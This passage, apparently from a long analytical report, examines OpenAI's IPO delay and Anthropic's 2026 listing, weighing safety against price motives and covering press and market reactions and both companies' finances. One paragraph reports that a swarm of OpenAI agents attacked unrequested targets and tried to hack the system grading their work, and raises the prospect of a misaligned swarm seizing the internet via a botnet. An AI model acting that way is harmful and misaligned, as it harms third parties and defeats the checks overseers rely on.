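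| 8 June | Altman tells staff that rapid self-improvement could favour a delay | Safety, or a higher price later |
| 16 to 23 June | SpaceX's shares fall by about a third | Price |
| 25 June | The New York Times reports that Altman will not accept less than $1 trillion | Price |
| 19 August | Friar says 2027, or 2026 if growth keeps speeding up | Readiness and price |
| 8 September | Coxon resigns from Anthropic and publishes his warning | Safety |
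| 12 September | Fortune publishes the interview in which Altman rules out 2026 | Safety |

The day after the Fortune interview appeared, Stan stressed that OpenAI's IPO date had been 2027 "for months", while the stated reason changed between valuation, readiness and safety. She added that this "does not make the safety explanation untrue". She is right that OpenAI did not begin leaning towards 2027 in September, and nobody can credit that shift to Coxon's warning. But she places Friar's all-hands meeting before the June reports, although it took place almost two months after them. Once the meeting is dated correctly, the reasons no longer form a sequence ending with safety. Friar's doubts about readiness came first, Altman raised self-improvement in early June, and the reports about price followed.

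Altman's June message is the best evidence against the view that safety was an afterthought. He sent it before SpaceX's shares had begun trading, so he cannot have been making excuses for their fall. PYMNTS's *OpenAI CEO Tells Staff to Expect IPO ‘Within the Next Year’* (2026), citing The Information, reports that the message's cautious tone contrasted with a growing view among investors that OpenAI and Anthropic were racing to list as soon as they could. The message shows that Altman had a reason other than the current share price, but not that this reason was decisive, since he still expected an IPO within a year.

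In August, three weeks before the Fortune interview, Friar left open a 2026 listing if growth continued. Growth was strong. She told staff that the revenue run rate had risen 35% so far that quarter. OpenAI also still had time, since at Anthropic's pace it could have listed in late November. Altman therefore gave up an option that Friar had kept open when he ruled out 2026. The September safety alarm is one plausible reason. Another is that OpenAI's prospects of getting a $1 trillion valuation had not improved enough. Nolan reported on 9 September that the timeline had already slipped, which suggests that the change was under way by the time Coxon resigned.

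Garfinkle's headline on 15 September read "markets aren't the culprit", but that claim relied on Altman's own account. Altman had an incentive to give that account, because saying that investors would not pay $1 trillion would have weakened OpenAI's position in the tender offer and its next fundraising round. Safety was a more attractive explanation for a delay that the company might have needed anyway. His incentive is not evidence that the explanation was false, though, and he had voiced concerns about public shareholders since 2023.

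Price and safety could both have played a part. Altman had pressed hard for an early date, so he would probably have gone ahead in 2026 if SpaceX's price had held and the advisers had promised $1 trillion. Price therefore explains the June decision better than safety does. September is harder to judge because nobody is known to have offered him $1 trillion that month, so we can't tell whether he would have turned it down for the sake of safety.

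The two motives also affect each other. A safety incident that leads OpenAI to pause training slows the growth that its price depends on. Public alarm about AI can also lower share prices across the industry, as it may have done on the Monday after Altman's announcement. Even a chief executive who cared only about the price would have had reason not to sell shares that week.

OpenAI's use of the extra time gives some further evidence. Constantin reported that by December its president, Greg Brockman, had written a memo making "time-discounted revenue" the company's "north star" ahead of the 2027 listing. The phrase presumably means that money earned soon counts for more than money earned later. Other reports at the time said OpenAI's sales growth had stalled. A company preparing to justify a trillion-dollar valuation would set itself that goal, but the goal is harder to reconcile with Altman's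 remark to Vanity Fair that OpenAI was ready to grow its revenue more slowly than it could.

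## Anthropic's case for listing now

Altman's advisers doubted that the market would value OpenAI at $1 trillion. Anthropic's backers, however, were modelling a valuation of at least $2 trillion and an October listing that could raise around $100 billion, Stanciuc (2026) reported on 22 August in *Anthropic could raise $100bn, ten times Europe's largest listing in decades*. Anthropic said it had set no target.

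### The plan reported in September

Most of the plan was public by 12 September. Two people told Reuters that Nvidia was in talks to become an anchor investor, one that commits to buying shares before the general sale (*Nvidia in talks to invest in Anthropic’s mega IPO, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). One of them said Nvidia might invest up to $10 billion. Anthropic wanted to raise up to $100 billion at a valuation of about $2 trillion, and to finish before the US midterm elections in early November. Business Insider reported that it had chosen to list on Nasdaq. The earliest date under discussion for the IPO was mid-October.

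Randall's sources said the discussions were preliminary and could change. The timetable did change. Anthropic published its S-1 on 26 October, so under the 15-day rule its roadshow could not begin before 10 November, a week after the election. The choice of exchange stayed the same, and in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) Anthropic says it has applied to list on Nasdaq under the symbol "ANT". It eventually raised less than the maximum it had considered.

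An anchor investor reassures other buyers because a large, well-informed company has already agreed to take part. But Nvidia would have been a less independent judge than most, because Anthropic relies heavily on Nvidia's chips and would have spent some of the IPO money on them.

The $2 trillion figure also needs some caution, since the backers modelling it already owned shares. But if it was even roughly right, it gave Anthropic a strong reason to sell that its executives did not mention. To raise $100 billion, the existing owners would give up 5% of the company at a $2 trillion valuation, compared with about 10% at May's valuation of $965 billion. Anthropic could hope to double its valuation in less than six months, while Altman was holding out for 17% more than OpenAI's last one.

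### Paying for computing

Anthropic's executives said little about why they wanted to list, partly because securities law bars a company from promoting an offering before its S-1 is public. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, gave the fullest explanation on 4 June, three days after the confidential submission. She told a Bloomberg conference that training AI models and running them for customers has "a really big upfront cost", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic President Says Training Costs Drive AI Companies Toward Public Market* (2026). She guessed that the leading developers would over time "need access to capital", and thought the public market "very well suited to that". She would not say whether Anthropic was racing to list first.

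Her argument gives every leading developer, including OpenAI, a reason to list eventually, but "over time" sets no date. The case for listing in 2026 is weaker, because Anthropic was not short of money. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a detailed review of the filing, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, and concludes that it had "spent very little money".

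However, Anthropic had committed to spend far more than that on compute, more than $600 billion stretching into the 2030s, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic files to go public* (2026). The cash on hand would cover about a fifth of this, and the rest would have to come from customers or new investors. A company in that position may sensibly raise money years before it runs short, especially when investors are offering a high price.

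The S-1 opens with a letter from the founders, who call AI "one of the most consequential technologies in human history". CBS News' *Anthropic files for IPO, touting AI's ability to "improve how humans live"* (2026) reported that the company also promotes AI's power to better people's lives. Anthropic defends the scale of its spending too. Collins (2026), in *Anthropic unveils plans for largest stock market listing in history*, quotes the filing on investments that "may seem irresponsibly large at first glance". The implication is that they look reasonable to someone who expects AI to become as important as the founders do, but investors who doubt that forecast have little reason to accept the spending.

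Daniela Amodei had been more cautious in June, when she said Anthropic did not want to buy more computing capacity than it could use well, according to Bloomberg's report of the conference, as retold in 杨's article *Anthropic：高昂的计算成本是推动IPO的主因* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. According to TechSpot, Anthropic treats its capacity as a single pool and moves it between research, training, internal work and customers. If it slowed the training of new models, it could use the spare capacity to serve existing ones. Large commitments are therefore compatible with slower development, provided that customers keep buying the existing models while rivals release better ones.

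Existing shareholders sold some of the shares in the offering, and Anthropic received nothing from those sales. The IPO let these shareholders turn part of their stake into cash. That is a normal purpose of a listing, but the cost of computing does not explain these sales.

### The advantage of going first

One argument for listing before OpenAI is that the company that goes first "gets to define 'the playing field'", as Lise Buyer, founder of the IPO advisory firm Class V Group, said in Morningstar's *What Happens if OpenAI Delays Its IPO to 2027?*. That company influences which other companies investors compare it with, what valuation seems normal and which numbers count as success. A competitor that lists later has to accept those choices or explain why investors should judge it differently.

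Anthropic and OpenAI look best on different measures. An investor who values an AI company by the size of its audience will favour OpenAI. Anthropic's strength is its business customers. It reported in its S-1 that more than 11,900 customers paid it at least $100,000 a year and about 250 paid more than $10 million. If investors get used to judging AI companies by their large business customers, OpenAI will have to publish comparable figures or explain why it has not.

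Morningstar lists some practical benefits as well. A listed company can offer recruits shares they can easily sell, and can use its shares to buy other businesses. Corporate customers may also trust a supplier more if it publishes regular accounts. A company gets these benefits even if it lists second, but listing first gives it an advantage until its rival lists.

Buyer also saw an advantage in listing second, as Rolfes of PitchBook had in June, because the second company can learn from the first. Rolfes doubted that the order should matter much. He told Morningstar that Anthropic would do better to time its IPO to Claude's capabilities and a resolution with the US government, so that investors would price the company on its lasting advantages.

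The first-mover argument explains why Anthropic hurried in June better than why it continued in September. In June both companies had submitted drafts, and either might have listed in the autumn. Once Altman had ruled out 2026, Anthropic could have waited until at least the new year and still gone first. It went ahead anyway, so it must have had other reasons for listing that autumn, such as the high price or a wish to raise money while investors were willing to provide it.

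### What Amodei proposed on 12 September

Dario Amodei published his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) about 13 hours after The Straits Times carried the report on Nvidia. He writes that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", but that progress "will still seem fast" and that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Pacing would mean that developers take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and that outside evaluators confirm they have done so.

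Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He thinks this process could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control the systems, and that developers should pursue it "very carefully, if at all". The second is the attack on Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to and tried to hack the system grading their work. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

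His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order.

| Step | What it involves | Who has to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outside experts, such as the research group METR, get continuing access like that of employees. They check safety practices, report incidents and examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished products. | Each company alone; Anthropic committed itself at once |
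| Democratic coordination | Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. | The industry, with government support because some forms of coordination raise legal problems |
| Global coordination | Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. | Governments, including China's |

Amodei borrowed the idea of embedded evaluators from banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. *Anthropic wants to slow AI down* (Vonk, 2026) points out that this was the only step Anthropic itself committed to, and that the other two were requests to everybody else. The pledge had substance, because outsiders would see problems that a company could otherwise keep to itself. But evaluators who can observe and report do not by themselves slow AI development.

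Amodei thought that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous behaviour from them. He argued that researchers could now learn a great deal by studying existing models.

He makes this case and introduces the three steps without mentioning the IPO. The legal limits on promoting an offering gave him good reason to leave it out.

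His timetable makes the essay harder to reconcile with a listing that autumn. If a dangerous swarm could appear within 6 to 12 months, the most worrying period would run from March to September 2027, and Anthropic would be a newly listed company throughout. Altman cited the prospect of difficult safety decisions as his reason for keeping OpenAI private.

### How raising money and slowing down could fit together

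On the same day in June that Daniela Amodei told the Bloomberg conference about the need for capital, Anthropic published a blog post by Marina Favaro, its policy lead, and Jack Clark, a co-founder. According to 杨, they wrote that slowing AI development worldwide would probably be good and that the world should have the option of a temporary pause. They also warned that a developer that kept going while others paused might take the lead.

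That warning is central to the case for doing both. If Anthropic slows down alone, a less careful company may take its place, with little gain in safety. Amodei writes in the September essay that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Until the leading developers agree to slow down together, Anthropic needs enough money to stay near the front, where governments and rivals have reason to listen to it.

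After the IPO, Amodei (2026) explained the importance of influence more fully in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He describes a "Race to the Top", in which one company's good practices put pressure on the others. For example, when someone joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This is Amodei's account of his own company, but a critic of its strategy, writing as CA23 on the forum LessWrong, partly agrees. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) grants that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices and that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy.

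Amodei's idea of slowing down also leaves plenty of room for growth. On the day Anthropic listed, he told CNBC that AI's help in building AI was like a car that could suddenly do 200 miles an hour when its driver was used to 60. *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (Huamani, 2026) quotes him describing Anthropic's approach as "maybe let's only drive at 90 miles an hour" and spending the rest of the gain on building the model properly. Ninety is less than half the possible speed but 50% faster than before, so investors are still buying into a company that plans to speed up.

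Amodei and Altman seem to have had different slowdowns in mind. Altman worried about how shareholders would react to choices that cost OpenAI money. Amodei mainly wanted a slowdown that applied to every leading developer, which would give Anthropic's shareholders less reason to complain because no competitor could gain from the company's restraint. If Anthropic has to slow down alone, it faces the same shareholder problem that worried Altman.

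### Where the argument could fail

Anthropic needed capital, but a company can raise capital without listing. Anthropic had done so in May, and OpenAI's private round in March was larger than Anthropic's record IPO. The need for capital therefore justifies the IPO only if private investors would not keep supplying such sums, or would do so only on worse terms. Daniela Amodei's remarks support this, but she offered them as a guess.

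Staying near the front may also speed up the race. Amodei admits this in the November essay, where he writes that leading helps Anthropic pull its rivals towards better practices, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He believes Anthropic's record justifies the strategy overall, but the S-1 gives reason for doubt. In it, Anthropic presents "closing the loop" as one of its biggest structural advantages. By this it means that Claude runs experiments, generates training data and writes code for its own successors. Mowshowitz reads this as recursive self-improvement, and as the company's core business plan, because Anthropic says it will lose to its rivals without it. So investors were paying partly for the process that Amodei had said developers should pursue very carefully, if at all.

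A developer that pauses for safety work at a dangerous moment will fall behind if the pause lasts longer than its lead. CA23 expects Anthropic's lead to be less than a month, and alignment researchers could do little in that time. If CA23 is right, spending money to stay ahead would leave Anthropic very little room for caution, and a longer pause would depend almost entirely on reaching an agreement.

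Agreement may not come. Favaro and Clark compared the task to nuclear arms treaties and conceded that compliance would be harder to verify, because training runs are easier to hide than missile silos. There had been some progress by the end of November. Amodei reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and that the voluntary accord between AI companies and the White House recommended similar steps. He also welcomed a hotline with China for reporting incidents, but none of these measures limits how fast anyone may develop AI.

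Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing its own IPO. The joint slowdown Amodei proposed could preserve the leader's advantage, so it served his company's interests as well as his principles. Altman and Musk nevertheless responded favourably, and they would have had reason to object if they had thought its main effect was to keep Anthropic ahead. Karpf's question about whether the industry should regulate itself at all is still fair.

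Others object to the way Anthropic uses its influence. *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), a LessWrong post from the day of the listing, discusses the claim that a company may join a dangerous race if it can run more safely than its competitors. So8res is unsure whether the claim is right, but argues that anyone who accepts it takes on a greater duty to "change the circumstances". By that standard, Anthropic has to push for an agreement as hard as it can, even to its own detriment, rather than just stay in business and recommend coordination.

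Mowshowitz found little sign of such willingness in the S-1. In his reading, Anthropic offered investors the embedded evaluators but made the rest of its pacing plan conditional on the whole industry joining in. Anthropic later acted less rigidly. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* on 30 November, 11 days after the shares began trading, that Amodei had disclosed a training delay in an essay. Amodei also writes there that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. If so, a developer can slow down somewhat on its own and remain influential, which weakens the claim that only a joint slowdown is worthwhile.

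## How investors and the press read the contrast

Within three days of Altman's interview and Amodei's essay, commentators had settled on four interpretations. Some outlets accepted that OpenAI was delaying its IPO for safety reasons. Sceptics suspected that it was citing safety to hide financial trouble. Others focused more on Anthropic, which was urging restraint while preparing to raise a record sum. Several analysts doubted that investors would care about the warnings at all.

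### Taking Altman at his word

On 13 September, The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026) stated in its own voice that OpenAI was "prioritising safety". Duprey's *IPO Delayed* (2026) went further, putting Altman's remarks under a subheading that called safety and alignment the "real reason". But Duprey's article also mentions that OpenAI had explored a $1 trillion listing and paused the effort in June, three months before the safety alarm that supposedly explained the delay.

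Other reporters were more careful about the cause of OpenAI's delay. Berkowitz and Phifer's headline attributed the explanation to Altman. *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026) links the delay and the fears with "as", which leaves open whether one caused the other.

Barmann (2026), in *OpenAI Won't Go Public This Year Amid Rising Fears About AI*, suggested instead that OpenAI's leaders had concluded it was a bad time to chase profits because more and more people believed AI could kill them. That concern is about the public's reaction, and it would apply even if the technology were safe. A company waiting only for public fear to pass could list without making its models safer, which it would have to do if it were waiting because they were dangerous. Altman's condition about "what the moment is like in society" fits either motive.

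### Safety as cover for weaker finances

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, doubted OpenAI's IPO plans months before Altman gave safety as the reason for delay. Marcus (2026) wrote on 10 June that he would not be surprised if the plans fell apart. He compared OpenAI to WeWork, the office-rental company that abandoned its IPO in 2019 after investors read its prospectus. The New York Times reported the likely delay on 25 June. Marcus had long made this comparison, so the timing may have been partly luck.

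*Why OpenAI Paused Its IPO* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), published on 13 September, called safety only part of a "perfect storm" that also included the cost of computing, growing losses, unstable valuations, opposition to data centres and closer attention from regulators. It gave much less credence to a claim then circulating that banks had stopped funding AI. News the next day supported that doubt. *SoftBank slides as it borrows $11.87bn more for OpenAI* (Stanciuc, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that SoftBank had sought $10 billion to fund its investment in OpenAI and that about 20 banks had committed $11.87 billion.

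Garfinkle was more guarded in Fortune. She called the safety fears "deeply valid", but wondered whether "apocalyptic fears of the future" were easier to talk about than "concerns of the present". She noted how much money investors had at stake, and concluded that all sorts of things were probably true. She did not say OpenAI's finances were weak or accuse Altman of hiding anything.

Her caution was justified. Critics who call safety a cover need evidence that Altman would have taken OpenAI public in September if its finances had been better, and neither Hetzscholdt nor Garfinkle offers any.

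### The charge that Anthropic contradicted itself

Since June, critics had accused Anthropic of saying one thing and doing another. On 4 June, three days after announcing its confidential submission, Anthropic published "When AI builds itself", the post in which Favaro and Clark said the world should have the option of a pause. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) noted how quickly the post followed the filing. R&D World presented the post alongside Daniela Amodei's comments about the need for capital and a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI would absorb about $7.6 trillion of capital spending from 2026 to 2031. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which it described as its most capable public model so far.

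The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* used this sequence to argue that both companies' actions were better evidence of their intentions than their warnings. A company loses nothing by calling for coordination, the article argued, but it commits itself when it launches a model or prepares to sell shares. On the day OpenAI announced its own submission, Altman and his chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed an international organization with the power to slow frontier AI. Both companies were also giving software developers free or extra use of their tools. On the least charitable view, the article said, the warnings were "reputational insurance" that the companies could point to if something went wrong. Neither company answered the outlet's questions about the tension between their warnings and their actions.

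By September, critics could also point to the $517 billion of compute commitments that Anthropic had taken on in 11 months, a period that included the June call for a pause. Randall cited the figure and found the gap between Amodei's rhetoric and the company's commercial momentum "hard to ignore".

The $2 trillion valuation Anthropic hoped for strengthens the charge. Randall reported that the company's run rate had passed $65 billion by the end of July, so the valuation would be about 31 times revenue, compared with about 21 times in May. Buyers in the IPO would be paying for much more future growth than investors had in the spring, while Anthropic's chief executive was asking for slower progress in the technology that produced it. Altman's decision made this more awkward, because he shared Amodei's concern and had put off OpenAI's listing.

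Bloomberg also recalled the older accusation that Anthropic's warnings are "doom marketing". That accusation fits poorly with the charge of contradiction. If the warnings help sell shares, they serve the same purpose as the IPO, and Anthropic is cynical but consistent. If they instead put investors off, Anthropic was making its own offering harder to sell, which is some evidence that it meant the warnings.

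Anthropic's best reply is that it never promised to slow down alone. Gizmodo's *Anthropic (Sorta) Calls for Pause on AI Development* quotes the pledge in Anthropic's June post. Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if a system existed for checking that developers had really slowed down, and if others near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner". Because slowing down alone would help its competitors, Anthropic can without contradiction ask for a joint slowdown and keep buying chips until it gets one. The Next Web accepted that this charitable reading was possible, and that both companies might want rules that bound their rivals equally.

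The reply clears Anthropic of inconsistency but doesn't remove its conflict of interest. If Anthropic sells shares to fund its expansion, it has more to lose from the limit it is campaigning for, and its new shareholders may want it to campaign less hard. The pledge, which Gizmodo called "halfhearted", is also weak because it says only what Anthropic "expects" to do and doesn't bind the company. Gizmodo also wrote that the law would require Anthropic, once listed, to do what was best for its shareholders. That overstates the effect of a listing, because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation.

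### Why investors might ignore the warnings

Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment bank D.A. Davidson, thought investors had little reason to see the calls for a slowdown as bad news. He told CNBC, in remarks quoted by Randall, that the companies would have to be "genuine" and say they would not go public, use more compute or train more models. "That's not what they're saying," he added. Of these, OpenAI had given up only the IPO, and only for that year. It had started training a much more powerful model the same week, and Amodei had written that pacing did not mean halting training.

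Luria repeated the point in Fortune's *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026). He pointed out that the companies had not announced a moratorium on training. In his view, either everybody races ahead or everybody agrees to slow down, and until the companies said they had agreed, "they're not actually slowing down".

He also said that a slowdown in AI progress would hurt chipmakers such as Nvidia, and companies such as CoreWeave that rent out AI computing capacity, because they depend on Microsoft, Amazon and Google building data centres. Those three have to keep building to meet demand while AI improves quickly. If progress slowed, they could stop building and earn money from the capacity they already had, much as Amazon's cash flow surged after it cut back on new warehouses following the pandemic.

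The technology analyst Dan Ives was similarly calm, but for a different reason. He argued on X that if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, Meta, software companies and other developers would use the time to catch up. China was not slowing down, and the Chinese developer Z.AI had just raised $5 billion.

Most of the strategists who spoke to Bloomberg that weekend agreed that any damage would be brief, as the headline of Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s AI Warning May Weigh on Chips, But Trade Seen Intact* (2026) indicates. 财联社's *AI领头羊”放慢节奏影响几何* (2026), a Chinese news agency's account of the same opinions, gives their reasons:

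- Gary Tan, a portfolio manager at Allspring Global Investments, expected some short-term pressure. Like Ives, he doubted that other developers would accept their current rank and slow down.
- Billy Leung, a strategist at Global X, thought a slower pace would not change spending on chips, power and infrastructure. It would lengthen the development cycle and give companies more time to make money from existing models.
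- Charu Chanana, chief investment strategist at Saxo, was the most cautious. She warned that the valuations of technology companies assumed continued rapid progress in models, though she expected extra spending on cybersecurity and AI monitoring to offset some of the damage.

These are the opinions of a few professionals, not a representative poll, and some of them manage or sell funds that would lose money in a panic. They also disagree: Leung thought infrastructure spending would survive a real slowdown, while Luria thought it would collapse. If investors agreed with Leung, they had no reason to mark down chipmakers' shares more than those of the cloud companies that buy the chips.

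### The sell-off of 14 September

On Monday they fell much further. The table's figures for the American indices come from Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026), and those for American chipmakers come from The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026). The Asian and European company figures, except SoftBank's low point, are CNBC's, as reported in Chinese in 凤凰网科技's *美科技领袖呼吁放缓AI开发，全球AI股普跌* (2026).

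| Share or index | Move on 14 September | When measured | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoftBank | Down as much as 13%, later 10% | During the day | Stanciuc; 凤凰网科技 |
| SK Hynix (memory chips) | Down more than 6% | Close | 凤凰网科技 |
| Samsung Electronics | Down more than 4% | Close | 凤凰网科技 |
| ASML (chipmaking machines) | Down more than 4% | Morning | 凤凰网科技 |
| Nvidia | Down 3.3% | Close | The News International |
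| AMD | Down 4% | Close | The News International |
| Micron and Sandisk | Down about 5% | Close | The News International |
| Amazon | Down about 1.6% | Morning | Roytburg |
| Alphabet | Up almost 2% | Morning | Roytburg |
| Microsoft | Up 1.6% | Morning | Roytburg |
| Meta | Up about 1.4% | Morning | Roytburg |
| S&P 500 | Down 0.48% | Close | Xinhua |
| Nasdaq Composite | Down 0.56% | Close | Xinhua |
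| Dow Jones Industrial Average | Down 0.29% | Close | Xinhua |

The main American indices fell by only half a percent. Continuum Economics' *AI Equities* had warned that a significant delay to the OpenAI and Anthropic IPOs could cause a correction, usually defined as a fall of 10% or more, in AI stocks and the S&P 500. However, only OpenAI had announced a delay.

Investors had other reasons to sell that day. The 30-year Treasury yield reached 5.38%, Brent crude settled at almost $106 a barrel after Saudi Arabia shut a pipeline, and traders saw an 88% chance that the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates that Wednesday. Eleven days earlier, The Star's *Wells Fargo, JPMorgan turn cautious on US stocks* (2026) had already reported growing anxiety about whether the AI investment boom could last. American chip shares were 14% below their June peak before trading opened on Monday.

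Comparing companies is one way to separate these causes, because oil and interest rates affect nearly all of them. Nvidia fell about 2.8 percentage points more than the S&P 500, while Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta were rising that morning. At least some of those gains seem to have lasted, since the S&P sector that includes Alphabet and Meta closed up 2.79%. A lower forecast for AI spending would hurt the sellers of AI chips and help some of their biggest customers, which higher interest rates would not normally do, so the pattern fits Luria's account of a slowdown better than Leung's.

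The fall in chipmakers' shares fits less well with Luria's view that the slowdown wasn't real. If investors had been certain of that, they would have had no reason to sell the shares on the news. But a modest fall doesn't mean that they expected a moratorium either. If a real moratorium would cut Nvidia's value by, for illustration, 30%, a 2.8% fall would mean that investors thought one about nine percentage points more likely than they had on Friday. Share prices can move noticeably when an unlikely event becomes slightly more likely.

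Within days some observers thought the scare had passed. *AI 减速倡议没能砸垮芯片股*, published by the Chinese technology site 钛媒体 on 18 September, said in its headline that the calls for a slowdown had failed to bring down chip stocks and that investors seemed to care only about orders. Two months later, the warnings had not frightened off Anthropic's buyers. Its shares closed their first day up 17% even as the wider market fell, according to *AI stocks are selling off after Anthropic’s record IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

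### How much of the fall was about OpenAI's IPO

The September sell-off is weak evidence of how investors read the IPO delay, because Amodei's essay, Altman's support for it, the delay and the talk of an industry pact all reached them over the same weekend. Each could have lowered chipmakers' shares. A slowdown would reduce demand for chips, and the IPO delay might too, if it left OpenAI with less money to buy them.

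SoftBank's share price in June gives clearer evidence of how investors read the delay. The shares fell 13% on 26 June, the day after the New York Times reported that OpenAI was leaning towards 2027. IANS's *SoftBank stock plunges 13 pc on reports of possible OpenAI IPO delay* (2026) called it the biggest fall within a trading day in more than three months. Expectations of an OpenAI listing had helped lift SoftBank's market value above Toyota's. A listing would have put a public price on one of SoftBank's largest holdings, and market participants hoped it would narrow the discount at which SoftBank's shares traded.

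The June reports revealed that OpenAI might delay its IPO and that its advisers doubted the market would value the company at $1 trillion in 2026. Either piece of news gave SoftBank's shareholders a reason to sell, so the fall in SoftBank's share price doesn't measure the effect of the possible delay alone. The fall does show that investors cared about OpenAI's listing plans well before Altman publicly connected them to safety.

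SoftBank's shares again fell by as much as 13% on 14 September, but this fall is harder to interpret than the one in June. The delay was mostly known by then, because Friar had told staff in August that OpenAI would be public in 2027 and had left only a conditional chance of an earlier date. If investors had already marked SoftBank down in June for a probable delay, the loss of that remaining chance should have caused a much smaller fall in September.

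SoftBank's borrowing further complicates the comparison. Bloomberg reported the $11.87 billion loan on the day the shares fell. SoftBank was also preparing to repay $25.9 billion of an earlier loan on 15 September and meeting investors about selling $10 billion to $20 billion of high-risk bonds. Heavy debt tends to make a company's share price volatile, because it magnifies the effect on shareholders of any change in the value of the company's investments. The September drop was SoftBank's steepest since 17 July, when its shares fell at least as sharply for reasons that could not have included Altman's interview or Amodei's essay.

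Comparing SoftBank with SK Hynix helps a little in judging how investors reacted to the IPO delay. Both companies depend on the AI boom, but only SoftBank had tens of billions of dollars in OpenAI. SoftBank's 10% loss was about four percentage points larger than SK Hynix's. That gap also includes the effects of the new loan and SoftBank's existing debt, so the reaction to the delay itself is unlikely to have been large.

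A price for OpenAI itself would be better evidence. Traders can buy contracts tied to the valuations of private companies, though EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Contracts Offer Signals, Not Actual Valuations* warned in October against treating the prices as real valuations. Each dollar in the price of the ANTH contract represents $1 billion of implied value for Anthropic, but the holder owns no part of the company, so the price can differ from what an investor would pay for the shares.

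The change in such a price could still be informative even if its level is unreliable. Talk of a slowdown affected both companies, but the delay affected only OpenAI, so a fall in an OpenAI contract relative to an Anthropic one between 11 and 14 September would be better evidence of the delay's effect than Nvidia's share price. The comparison would still be imperfect, because a report that Nvidia might invest in Anthropic's IPO came out the same weekend and could have widened the gap by raising Anthropic's price. Coverage of the sell-off quoted listed shares rather than these contracts.

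## Whether the two companies' finances explain the choices

In 2025, OpenAI's revenue was nearly three times Anthropic's. By September 2026, Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in revenue and was taking in more cash than it spent. OpenAI was still growing, but in the second quarter its operating loss was almost twice its revenue.

Anthropic's figures are more reliable because it published most of them under securities law. It gave its first-half results in the S-1 of 26 October and added the third quarter in an amendment a week later, as Rijo reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). Tully (2026) calculates the company's cash flow in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*. For 2025, PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026) relies on a draft prospectus leaked in September. OpenAI's accounts are still private,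 so every figure for it in the table is a leak, a press report or a company projection.

| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI (leaked or reported) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, 2025 | Nearly $4.6 billion | $13.1 billion | PYMNTS; Rolfes |
| Revenue, second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | $6.7 billion | Rijo; The Next Web |
| Run rate | Over $65 billion (end of July) | Over $40 billion (August) | The Next Web |
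| Operating result, 2025 | Loss of over $8 billion | Loss of about $21 billion | PYMNTS; Rolfes |
| Operating result, second quarter of 2026 | Profit of $974 million | Loss of $12.3 billion | Rijo; The Next Web |
| Recent cash flow | Gained about $3.5 billion in the first half of 2026 | Burned $8 billion in 2025 and $3.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 | Tully; Rolfes |
| Projected cash burn | None published | $27 billion in 2026, $63 billion in 2027 | Rolfes |
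| Raised from investors | $141 billion | $181.2 billion | Mowshowitz; Rolfes |
| Compute | About $518 billion of commitments | Plan to spend about $600 billion by 2030 | PYMNTS; Rolfes |

The compute figures aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic had signed contracts while OpenAI was describing a plan. The operating losses also overstate how fast OpenAI was using cash. It lost about $21 billion on operations in 2025 but burned only $8 billion in cash, and Rolfes attributes most of the difference to non-cash charges. Even so, the two companies' cash flows were moving in opposite directions.

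Computing costs account for much of the contrast. In the last quarter of 2025, Anthropic earned less than 70 cents of revenue for each dollar it spent on compute. By the second quarter of 2026 it earned $2.08, according to Tully. Some of that improvement was temporary, because SpaceX was charging Anthropic a discounted introductory price for capacity. OpenAI paid Microsoft $17.2 billion in 2025, more than its entire revenue, largely for computing. It also serves hundreds of millions of free ChatGPT users. Between the first and second quarters of 2026, its revenue rose by about $1 billion and its operating loss by $3 billion.

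### Anthropic's $80.7 billion loss

Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, one of the largest half-year losses any company has had. Collins put the loss in his headline and called the company's finances "shaky". But investors had heard for months, correctly, that Anthropic was about to report its first operating profit.

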